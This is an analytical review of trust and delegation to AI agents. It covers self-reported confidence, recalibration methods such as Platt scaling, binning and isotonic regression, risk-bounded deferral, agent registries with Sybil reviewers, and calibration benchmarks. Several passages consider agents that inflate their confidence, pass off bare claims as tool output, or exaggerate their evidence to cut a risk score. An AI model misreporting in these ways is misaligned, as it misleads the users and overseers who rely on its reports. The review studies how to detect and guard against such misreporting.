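A record is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that only 19 of 84 runs (22.6%) that a benchmark had recorded as passes also passed four further checks. These tested whether the grader gave the same verdict again, whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether its final claim was true, and whether the result held over five runs. The standard is strict, because a run also fails if nobody can re-run the grader. Still, a trust score based on all 84 passes would include many results that might not recur.

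### Fewer errors and fewer decisions

Jlassi and colleagues compared the resolver with last-write-wins on rumours from Twitter (1,950 cases), questions with conflicting web sources (495) and a synthetic memory benchmark (3,456). They call a decision a wrong overwrite when the correct value was among the claims and the system chose another. The table lists the resolver's result first and the last-write-wins result second.

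| | Rumours | Questions | Synthetic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided (coverage) | 73.7% / 100% | 20.6% / 89.5% | 57.7% / 96.6% |
| Correct, among decided cases | 17.7% / 16.0% | 42.2% / 38.4% | 69.2% / 58.8% |
| Correct, among all cases | 13.0% / 16.0% | 8.7% / 34.3% | 39.9% / 56.8% |
| Wrong overwrites, among decided cases | not measurable | 3.9% / 12.2% | 12.7% / 23.3% |

On the synthetic benchmark, wrong overwrites fell from 23.3% to 12.7% of decided cases, but coverage fell from 96.6% to 57.7%. The drop in wrong overwrites was statistically significant on both datasets where it could be measured. The gain in accuracy among decided cases was significant only on the synthetic one. The trade may be worthwhile in a medical record, where a silent error could do far more harm than a postponed decision. A system that must always answer would do better with last-write-wins, which got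 more cases right on all three datasets.

The results do support using track records. On the synthetic benchmark, a version that used only historical trust had a wrong-overwrite rate of 13.3%, nearly as low as the full score's, with similar coverage (54.0%). A version that used only evidence had a rate of 24.2%, slightly worse than last-write-wins.

Jlassi and colleagues do not show that leaving out stated confidence helps, because none of the six policies they compare uses it. A fair test would compare the score with and without stated confidence, with both versions deciding the same share of cases, since any system can reduce its errors by deciding fewer. They cite earlier work for the risk that agents inflate their confidence, but they do not measure how often this happens or how much damage it does.

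The resolver gives equally relevant evidence of the same type the same value, so two bare claims made at the same moment by equally trusted agents always tie. Stated confidence could plausibly settle some of these ties if it carried any information. Excluding confidence also doesn't stop agents from cheating. Jlassi and colleagues concede that an agent with a valid signing key can misrepresent what kind of content it supplies. An agent that passed off a bare claim as a tool's output would raise the claim's evidence value from 0.30 to 0.85.

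### Evidence, recommendation and confidence as separate inputs

Dixon studies organisations that already have a tested way of making decisions and want to know how much weight to give an AI's advice. The examples come from investment. The AI produces three outputs, which the policy keeps apart: probabilities for the hidden state of the market, a recommended action, and its confidence. The organisation then acts on a blend:

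decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from the established process, and α is the authority given to the AI, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends holding 80% in shares and the reference process recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 results in holding 50%.

To choose α, the policy first updates its belief about the market with Bayes' rule. Suppose that it expected a calm market with probability 0.8 and a crisis with 0.2, and that the AI's evidence gives 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the pairs yields 0.24 and 0.14, and rescaling them to sum to 1 yields 63% for calm and 37% for a crisis. The policy then calculates how risky it is to act on this belief:

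Belief-at-Risk = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

*H* measures the belief's uncertainty from 0 to 1, *D* measures how far the belief has moved since the last decision, and *C* is the expected loss. A higher Belief-at-Risk increases the penalty for giving the AI authority. The policy selects α to maximize long-run value after this penalty and others, including one for departing from the reference process.

Stated confidence appears in none of these terms. Dixon proves that the best α stays the same if only stated confidence changes and everything else, including beliefs and recommendations, is held fixed, because the change affects none of the quantities that the policy compares. In a test on historical market data, Dixon varied stated confidence from 0.03 to 0.23 while holding the rest fixed, and the AI's authority stayed at 0.761.

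This indifference follows from the design, so the test confirms only that the software implements the formula correctly. It provides no evidence on whether confidence predicts good advice, and it used only low confidence values. Dixon notes that confidence can still matter if it changes the beliefs, the recommendations or the measures of reliability.

A companion test held confidence fixed and gradually replaced degraded AI evidence and recommendations with the originals. The AI's authority rose from 0.262 to 0.761, which Dixon interprets as a response to better evidence. But the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The test covered one stretch of market history, which may be misleading, and the policy does not aim to maximise returns. The fall is still a reason to be cautious about calling the evidence "better". As Dixon acknowledges, the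 test measured how close the inputs were to the AI's original output, not how well that output predicted the market.

The separation is also less complete than it looks, because the model supplies the evidence too. Suppose the previous belief was evenly split between two states, both would cause the same loss, and the policy has no other information. If the model gives one state a probability of 60%, *H* × (1 + *D*) is 0.99, but if it gives that state 95%, the product is 0.43. A model that exaggerated its evidence could cut the risk measure by more than half without changing its stated confidence. Records of past accuracy might expose the exaggeration, but only after enough outcomes were known.

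Dixon compares the policy with one that relies on stated confidence. The simulation tested six policies with AI systems of poor, unstable, improving or high quality. The table gives the average ranks of four of the policies, where lower is better. The governance rank is based on a score that rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation.

| Policy | Investment rank | Governance rank | Overall |
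|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon's policy | 3.00 | 1.25 | 2.125 |
| Confidence threshold | 3.00 | 4.25 | 3.625 |
| Past reliability only | 3.50 | 5.25 | 4.375 |
| Fixed authority | 4.25 | 5.25 | 4.750 |

The confidence rule tied with Dixon's policy on investment performance and did much worse on governance, where Dixon's policy has an advantage because it optimises a similar objective. The rule that used only past reliability did worse than the confidence rule on both measures, which is some evidence against replacing self-reports with track records. But the AI systems were simulated, so these rankings partly depend on how informative the simulated confidence was.

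### Self-declared profiles as a first filter

Hu and Rong consider agents that meet on the open internet, where they may have no shared employer or tested reference process. They distinguish six bases on which one agent can trust another.

| Basis | What trust rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | Issuers can be careless, and credentials go out of date |
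| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | Expensive, and a correct computation can still serve a bad goal |
| Stake | Money that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier clients | Fake reviews, and no information about newcomers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limits can also prevent useful work |

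Hu and Rong consider agents' claims about themselves the weakest basis for trust, because attackers can overstate their skills and language models can hallucinate competence. But agents still need claims to find each other, and no outside authority can keep certifying details that change constantly, such as whether an agent is available. Hu and Rong therefore use claims to choose candidates for further vetting by credentials, proofs, reputation or low-stakes trials. They accept claims and any available credentials for read-only tasks. For consequential actions, they require proofs and a stake that matches the worst possible loss. Reputation may rank the eligible agents but cannot replace the proofs.

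A2A's AgentCards are claims of this kind. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards. A signature can show who issued a card and that nobody has altered it, but the card may still list skills the agent doesn't have. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, of which only ten publish one that software following the standard can even read.

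*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to add checks to such profiles. It sets up one registry for agents' identities, one for client feedback and one for independent validation of the agents' work. Each identity links to a registration file in which the agent's owner describes what it does. According to the standard, the technology cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless, so it relies on feedback and validation to check them.

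Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined how this worked in practice on three blockchains up to May 2026. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service address. These figures support Hu and Rong's low opinion of claims, since most profiles did not lead to a usable agent.

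Reputation scores were not much more reliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on the three chains as likely Sybils, fake identities under common control. Without their feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents had no valid reviews left. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account, so a reputation score can be a disguised self-assessment.

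The flags are based on patterns in the data, such as reviewers whose first funds came from the same account, so some may be mistaken. Independent validation, meant as a stronger check, was not yet in confirmed use on any of the three chains. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score does not limit what a buyer can lose. An AI buyer that pays based on a high score alone may put any amount at risk.

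### Cold start

The hardest problem for this view is cold start, when a system has no track record to judge it by. The problem can return after a major update, when Hu and Rong recommend putting agents back on probation. Each time a developer replaces the underlying model, the old record becomes less useful.

In the shared-memory resolver, a newcomer can make up for its neutral trust of 0.5 with evidence. A newcomer's fresh claim with signed tool output scores (1 + 0.85 + 0.50)/3 = 0.78, higher than the 0.70 for a fresh but unsupported claim from an agent with a trust of 0.80. This works well for disputes about facts that a database or tool can confirm. It is much less helpful when a user wants to know whether a new agent can write a good legal brief, because no such evidence exists before the agent does the work.

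The Wilson bound makes the start even slower. An agent with a perfect record needs 12 successes in a row before its bound exceeds 0.75, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 28% chance of such a run. At that rate, 27 successes out of 30 give a bound of 0.74, just below the threshold, while 36 out of 40 give 0.77. A user who never delegates to an agent below the threshold will never generate this record, so someone else must provide the first tasks or the user must accept some trials.

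Dixon's policy has no special rule for new systems, but an organisation can set α to 0 and follow its reference process until it has learned more. An investment firm can learn fairly easily by recording the AI's recommendations without acting on them and comparing them with later prices. To learn anything from a programming task, somebody has to run and check the AI's attempt. The approach also offers little to users who have no tested process to follow, and that lack may be why they wanted an AI's help.

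Hu and Rong offer the widest choice of ways to handle newcomers. A credential lets an agent start with some trust because somebody else has tested it, although the issuer then faces the cold-start problem and has to pay for the tests. Constraints let a newcomer start with read-only access and gain permissions as it proves itself, and a small deposit gives it something to lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a similar system, in which agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value. These measures limit the damage a bad newcomer can do, but they don't predict whether a newcomer is good, so the user still has to supervise it and deal with failed trials.

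Excluding self-assessments loses the most information at this stage, when exaggerated reports are also hardest to expose. A compromise suggested by Hu and Rong's filter is to use an agent's profile to choose its trials but not to decide how much authority it gets. An agent that claims it can translate contracts would get a few short ones that a human has already translated. If the claim is false, the user loses the cost of the trial but does not sign a bad contract.

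## The view that self-reports should count only after testing against outcomes

If a user asks an agent how confident it is in each trial task and then checks the results, the user can learn how reliable the agent's self-reports are as well as how often it succeeds. Supporters of the third view want self-assessments to affect trust only on the basis of this comparison. They need not believe that a model has any insight into its own work. They think a user can interpret "95% sure" only by checking how often such reports turn out to be right, much as a doctor interpreting a positive test must know how often it comes back positive in healthy patients.

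### From a report to a probability

Suppose a model attempted 100 tasks and got 70 right. On each task, it reported "high" or "low" confidence. It reported "high" on 80% of the tasks it got right and 40% of those it got wrong.

| Report | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 56 | 12 | 68 | 0.82 |
| "Low" | 14 | 18 | 32 | 0.44 |
| All tasks | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

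Bayes' rule gives the same shares from the prior success rate and the two reporting rates:

P(right | "high") = (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.56/0.68 = 0.82

P(right | "low") = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.14/0.32 = 0.44

If the delegation threshold is 0.75, a user with this table delegates the "high" tasks and does the rest personally. With the payoffs used earlier, this nets 5.50 per task, compared with 5.00 for delegating nothing.

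The calculation is simpler in odds. A success rate of 0.70 means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. "High" is twice as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so it doubles the odds to 4.67, a probability of 0.82. "Low" is a third as common on right answers as on wrong ones (20% against 60%), so it divides the odds by three. Only these ratios affect the estimate. If the model reported "high" on 80% of its wrong answers too, a "high" report would leave the estimate at 0.70.

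We can also use the odds to work out when a self-report is worth asking for. The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, so a report of "high" justifies delegation only if the system's success rate was already above 0.60. If the rate was above 0.90, even a report of "low" leaves the estimate over the threshold. The report therefore changes the decision only for systems with success rates between 0.60 and 0.90.

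Now suppose that the success rate stays at 0.70 but the model starts to report "high" on 70% of its wrong answers, perhaps after an update or because it has begun to inflate its reports. The estimate after "high" falls to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.21) = 0.73, and delegation is no longer worthwhile. A user who keeps delegating the "high" tasks nets 4.83 per task, less than if they had never asked. Delegating these tasks stops being worthwhile once the model reports "high" on more than 62% of its wrong answers. The model's success rate doesn't show the change, because it is still 70%.

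### Recalibrating percentages

Recalibration does the same for models that state percentages. The simplest method, histogram binning, uses a table like the one above with more rows. The user groups checked answers into bins by stated confidence, as for the ECE, and replaces each stated figure with the share of right answers in its bin. If 28 of 40 answers given at 95% confidence were right, a new answer given at 95% is treated as having a 70% chance of being right.

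Binning treats each bin separately, so every bin needs enough answers. Platt scaling instead fits one smooth curve to all of them. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applies it in this form:

recalibrated confidence = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*)

Here *c* is the stated confidence, logit(*c*) = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) is its log odds, and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The user chooses *a* and *b* to fit the checked outcomes. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, a stated 95% becomes 72% and a stated 60% becomes 17%.

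Temperature scaling is a simpler method that has no *b* and only divides the log odds by a positive number *T*. It can lower 95% towards 50% but never below, because the log odds of 50% are zero and dividing by *T* doesn't change their sign. Shen proves that it therefore cannot calibrate a model that always reports more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, close to the method's theoretical minimum of 0.245, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

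Isotonic regression assumes only that higher stated confidence never means a lower success rate, and it fits the best step function with that property. Suppose answers given with 70%, 80% and 90% confidence are right 60%, 55% and 85% of the time, with equally many answers at each level. The method assigns 57.5% to the first two levels and 85% to the third. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. The two exceptions already had errors below 0.015.

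The best recalibration method varies. Isotonic regression often gave the largest improvements in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which recalibrated models' internal probabilities on maths questions. Platt scaling did best in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which studied the confidence readers perceive in a text. For delegation, Shen prefers Platt scaling because isotonic regression merges confidence levels. Across 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, so tasks could not be sorted by confidence. Merging isn't always a loss, since it happens only where the data do not show success rising with confidence.

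None of these methods improves discrimination. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map, such as a fitted Platt curve with positive *a*, leaves AUROC unchanged and leaves the user with the same choice of task groups to delegate. Gemma 3 12B was right on 89.2% of the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.509, so even after recalibration its reports would be little more useful than those of Model A in the earlier table.

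Sometimes the best map leads to no delegation at all. In *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026), the maps learned for three of four models put every answer on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, below the cut-off for answering. These three models then always abstained, which lowered their average loss because they were so poor at the questions.

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* objects to the whole approach, arguing that "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, not a measurement, so a listener should judge it by the reasons behind it and by whether the model responds to contrary evidence. This is a good objection in single cases. The 0.82 in the example is an average over all "high" tasks, and a user who can see that the model misread the question should disregard that figure. But someone who has to route thousands of tasks cannot weigh the reasons for each one, and even sincere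 reports backed by good reasons may often be wrong.

### Discounting a doubtful report

Older trust models usually weaken a doubtful report instead of translating it. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, designed such a model for software agents that ask third parties about a possible partner. The agent divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, five in the paper's illustration. When a source reports 0.95, the agent finds the earlier occasions on which that source gave a report in the same bin, and counts how often the partner then performed well. From these counts it computes ρ, the probability that the true success rate lies inside the bin. It then pulls the report towards 0.5, the value for no information:

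adjusted report = 0.5 + ρ × (report − 0.5)

With no history, ρ is 0.2 because the bin covers a fifth of the scale, so a reported 0.95 becomes 0.59. If 56 of 68 earlier cases in the bin were successes, as in the example, ρ is about 0.64, and the same report becomes 0.79.

In simulated markets with lying sources, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as a rival method that ignored reports far from the majority view, and unlike the rival, it improved with experience. In self-assessment, the model is the only source, so there is no majority to compare it with, and its errors have to be found by checking outcomes. When every source lied, however, TRAVOS did worse than always guessing 0.5. It also discards information that recalibration would keep. If a model says "95%" only when it is wrong, TRAVOS moves the estimate to 0.5, while binning would move it close to 0.

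Subjective logic has its own discounting operation. In the version that Ouattara and colleagues use, the weight *P* is the user's expected trust in the reporter:

*b*′ = *P* × *b*, *d*′ = *P* × *d*, *u*′ = 1 − *P* × (*b* + *d*)

A report of 0.95 with no stated uncertainty has *b* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.05. If it is given a weight of 0.3, the discounted opinion has a belief of 0.285, a disbelief of 0.015 and an uncertainty of 0.70. If the base rate is 0.68, the Beta score of the system with 14 successes and 6 failures, the expected value is 0.285 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.76. This is the weighted average 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.68.

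This is just above the threshold of 0.75, so the user delegates. With a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.3, the result would be 0.747 and the user would not delegate. So the decision depends on the weight, which expresses how far the user trusts the reporter. But nobody has checked that moving three-tenths of the way from 0.68 to the report matches the observed success rate.

The Bayesian example shows how far off the weight can be. If the model reports "high" by stating 95%, the original reporting rates raise the estimate from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a weight of 0.48. Once the model reports "high" on 70% of its wrong answers, the estimate rises only to 0.71, a weight of about 0.10. For some reports no weight is right. If the model reports "low" by stating 60%, every weighted average lies between 0.60 and 0.68, but Bayes' rule with the original rates gives 0.41.

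The choice of formula also matters. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) shows that the usual discounting rule has no clear interpretation in terms of evidence. That rule weights a report by the user's belief in the reporter alone, whereas the version above adds a share of the uncertainty. Suppose the user's belief in a reporter is 0.2, disbelief is 0.6 and uncertainty is 0.2, with a base rate of 0.5. The weight is 0.2 under the usual rule and 0.3 under the other, so the same report yields 0.73 or 0.76, on opposite sides of the threshold. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) describes, and questions, a third rule, which turns distrust of the reporter into disbelief in the claim and would give 0.33.

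Discounting makes most sense before anyone has compared reports with outcomes, because there are no reporting rates yet to put into Bayes' rule. A cautious designer can then choose a weight so small that no report alone can put a system over the threshold. In the example, a weight of 0.2 is small enough, because even a report of 100% would give only 0.74.

### Deferral below a cut-off

A system can use recalibrated confidence to decide which tasks to handle alone. It keeps a task if its confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. Shen describes such a policy by its coverage, the share of tasks the system keeps, and its risk, the error rate on those tasks. A lower cut-off keeps more tasks, so the best cut-off is the lowest one that keeps risk within the user's limit. If no cut-off does, the system defers every task.

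In the running example, keeping only the "high" tasks gives a coverage of 68% and a risk of 12/68, or 17.6%. This is within the 25% that a threshold of 0.75 allows, but the true error rate could be higher than the sample's. Shen therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the observed errors. For 12 errors in 68 tasks, the bound at 95% confidence is 27%, so 100 checked tasks are not enough. With 200 checked tasks in the same proportions (24 errors in 136 "high" tasks), the bound is 24% and the policy passes.

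Trying several cut-offs and picking the best makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by luck. To correct for this, Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of cut-offs tried. With only two cut-offs, the bound for 24 errors in 136 rises to just over 25%, and the policy fails again.

Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that elicit common misconceptions. Each certificate was based on 200 checked questions. Three of the 22 combinations of model and task received a certificate with a risk budget of 20%, and none did with a budget of 10%.

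| Certified combination | Errors if it answers everything | Share of questions kept | Errors on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Stated confidence contributed little to the first two results, since both models were within the error budget without deferring any questions. It brought a system with too many errors within the budget only in the third, where the model deferred more than half the questions. The cut-off for answering was a recalibrated confidence of 0.702. Recalibration lowered a stated 100% to 0.94, so the model answered. It lowered a stated 90% on a legal question about domestic violence to 0.696, so the model deferred, and its answer was wrong.

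Being refused a certificate does not show that a model is unsafe. Gemma 3 12B made errors on only 10.8% of the science test questions and still received no certificate at 20%. All eleven models are small by current standards, so the low number of certificates is weak evidence about the strongest systems, but checked answers are needed for any model.

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The user takes, say, 99 questions with known answers and scores how badly the right answer to each fits the model's output. The 90th-lowest score becomes the limit, and the set for a new question includes every candidate answer that scores no higher. If the new question is like the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it falls within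 the limit at least 90% of the time.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that this requires no assumptions about how the model works. It does require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the checked and new tasks would not change their joint probabilities. An extension called conformal risk control bounds the expected value of other losses, provided the loss moves in only one direction as the cut-off rises. Both guarantees are averages. The proof in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, bounds the expected loss on a new prompt. A user can't conclude from such a bound that a particular answer is right, or that hard tasks are as safe as easy ones.

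The choice of loss also matters. Conformal risk control can bound the share of all tasks that a system both keeps and gets wrong, because that share never increases as the cut-off rises. The share is 12% in the running example, but it would be lower, at 10%, for a system that kept ten tasks in 100 and failed at all ten. A user deciding whether to delegate needs the error rate among the tasks kept, which can rise or fall as the cut-off rises. Shen's certificate bounds that rate if new tasks are independent draws from the same source as the checked ones.

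These assumptions are harder to meet when an agent works in several steps, because each step depends on those before it. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, a small model hands some steps to a stronger one, and the system uses temperature scaling or isotonic regression to decide when. The paper acknowledges that this approach is meant only to give good calibration on average. The approach does not limit the chance of sending a particular step to the wrong model.

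### Reports are not outcomes

The most serious design error is to add self-assessments to the track record. Suppose the system with 14 successes and 6 failures reports 95% confidence on 100 further tasks that nobody checks. If a designer enters these reports as 95 successes and 5 failures, the Beta score rises from 15/22 (0.68) to 110/122 (0.90), and the uncertainty in subjective logic drops from 0.091 to 0.016. The system now looks more reliable and more thoroughly tested, although nobody has learned anything new about its work.

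Real outcomes correct the mistake very slowly. If the true success rate is 0.70, the score needs about 370 more checked tasks to fall back below 0.75, even if the designer adds no more reports. Until then, the user delegates tasks they would be better off doing themselves.

Discounting each report first barely helps, because a low weight slows the accumulation of false evidence but does not stop it. With a weight of 0.3, the discounted opinion from the earlier example is equivalent to 0.81 successes and 0.04 failures. One such report does little harm, but 100 of them raise the score to 0.895, compared with 0.902 without discounting.

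Merging an undiscounted report with the record is even worse because, as Škorić and colleagues explain, an opinion with zero uncertainty counts as infinite evidence and overwhelms whatever it is merged with. A single report of 0.95 would set the score to 0.95, and no finite number of failures could lower it. Their reputation system excludes such opinions and treats each participant's self-rating as completely uncertain, so it adds no evidence.

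Teacy and colleagues identified a similar problem with reports from third parties. A Beta distribution with parameters 540 and 280 has a mean of 0.66. Adding a source's claim of 200 successes and 200 failures lowers the mean to 0.61, while a claim of 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51. Both claims imply the same 50% success rate, so a dishonest source can gain influence just by claiming more experience.

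In a sound design, a self-assessment can adjust the estimate only for the task it describes. The system keeps a count of successes and failures and a table comparing self-assessments with outcomes. It updates both only when someone checks a task, no matter how confident the model was.

### When an earlier test still applies

A comparison of self-reports with outcomes is only as reliable as the test used to measure the outcomes. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and its stated confidence would have provided no useful information. Shen shuffled the options before testing the models, which cut that program's score to 24.8%.

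The checked tasks must also resemble the new ones. When Shen applied cut-offs set on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% risk budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Even a change of format can matter. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a binned map on ordinary text, then capitalised the same text. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The original map reduced the error to 0.169, and a map fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116.

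A user has to check answers to identify such changes, because different causes can produce the same mix of reports. In the running example, the share of "high" reports rises from 68% to 77% when the model starts to report "high" on 70% of its wrong answers. The share would also reach 77% if the reporting rates stayed the same but easier tasks raised the success rate to 0.925. An answer reported as "high" would be correct with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

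Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on new tasks if all its checked answers come from old ones. Some pairs of situations look identical to any such method, and it will have a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of them. The proof also limits what to expect from projects such as *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which trains one calibrator on three models and applies it to others it has not seen. Such a calibrator may work well in practice, but confirming that requires outcomes from the new models.

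Recalibrating with a few outcomes from a new domain can do less harm than reusing a map fitted on an old one. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that stated how likely another model's answer was to be correct, and moved recalibration maps between eight domains. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain had a harm rate of 0.34, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 checked answers from the new domain had a harm rate of 0.09. Each test set had only 24 questions, so single results are noisy, but the study covered 1,176 transfers. Because the models were judging other models' work, the result may not carry over exactly to self-assessment.

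A new model needs a new test as well. In the cases that temperature scaling could correct, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with one temperature for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task. A prudent user will therefore treat an updated model as a different one until somebody has tested it. Prompt wording may matter less. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, their accuracy changed by at most four points and the general pattern of overconfidence stayed the same. That is too little evidence to assume that a map holds for every wording, especially when retesting is easy.

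Finally, each bin needs enough cases. The 40% rate of "high" reports on wrong answers comes from 12 cases in 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. The upper end is close to the 62% at which delegation stops being worthwhile. After 20 tasks the user would have only six wrong answers. Percentage reports divide the cases among more bins, and models use the scale unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that three models placed fewer than 5% of their reports below 50%, so the lower bins fill very slowly. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a whole dataset, which leaves few possible cut-offs.

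### Signals that share a source

A user may have signals besides the report, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked several times. Suppose that agreement between repeated answers is also twice as common on right answers as on wrong ones. Doubling the odds for the "high" report and again for the agreement raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.90. This is correct only if the two signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. If they always occur together, doubling the odds a second time counts the same evidence twice, and the estimate should stay at 0.82.

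Ouattara and colleagues use thermometers to illustrate the problem. Two of the same type in the same place are likely to share errors, so one should average their readings. Readings from two that work on different principles can count as separate evidence. A model's stated confidence and its repeated answers are like the first pair, because a misconception the model has learned can affect both.

The overlap may be only partial. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats stated confidence as an independent predictor of behaviour alongside the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and recalibrates it to rule out poor calibration as the explanation. A user can fit two signals to checked outcomes at once instead of guessing how much they overlap. One of the baselines in *Pinocchio* (2026) does this with stated confidence and response length,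 using a two-input version of Platt scaling. If the second signal repeats the first, the fit gives the pair little more weight than either would have alone.

The prior can also contain some of the same information as the report. If the user has already sorted tasks by difficulty and given each group its own success rate, a report that only reflects difficulty should not change the estimate again. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that most of the information in self-rated effort disappeared once they controlled for another model's difficulty rating, which suggests that this overlap is common. To avoid counting difficulty twice, the user has to measure the reporting rates separately for easy and hard tasks.

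Delegating only "high" tasks can itself cause the overlap, because every new entry in the track record then comes from a "high" task and the record's success rate moves from 0.70 towards 0.82. If the user takes 0.82 as the new prior and doubles the odds for the next "high" report, the estimate becomes 0.90, although the model hasn't changed. The mistake can also hide a real decline. If the success rate on "high" tasks falls to 0.73, the same procedure gives an estimate of 0.84 and the user keeps delegating. To avoid this, the user can record the success rate on "high" tasks separately and use it as the estimate without doubling the odds. Alternatively, the system can also attempt a random sample of "low" tasks and someone can check the results, which keeps the overall success rate and both reporting rates up to date.

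## Does stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Recalibration helps only if a model states different confidence on right and wrong answers. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can state calibrated confidence with suitable prompts. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Miao Xiong and colleagues found the same year that models' stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models.

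Providers of commercial models now often withhold those probabilities, so many users can only ask the model how confident it is. Developers also seem to publish less about calibration than they used to. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 covered it, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* found no calibration figures in the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

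### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for Confidence Bench and kept them private so that they would not end up in training data. The questions fall into four categories of fifty:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- multi-step arithmetic in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option
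- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- facts that are unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Fifteen models (counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models) answered every question three times. A refusal counted as a random guess at 25% confidence.

The table shows nine of the models and a human volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

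| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
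| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

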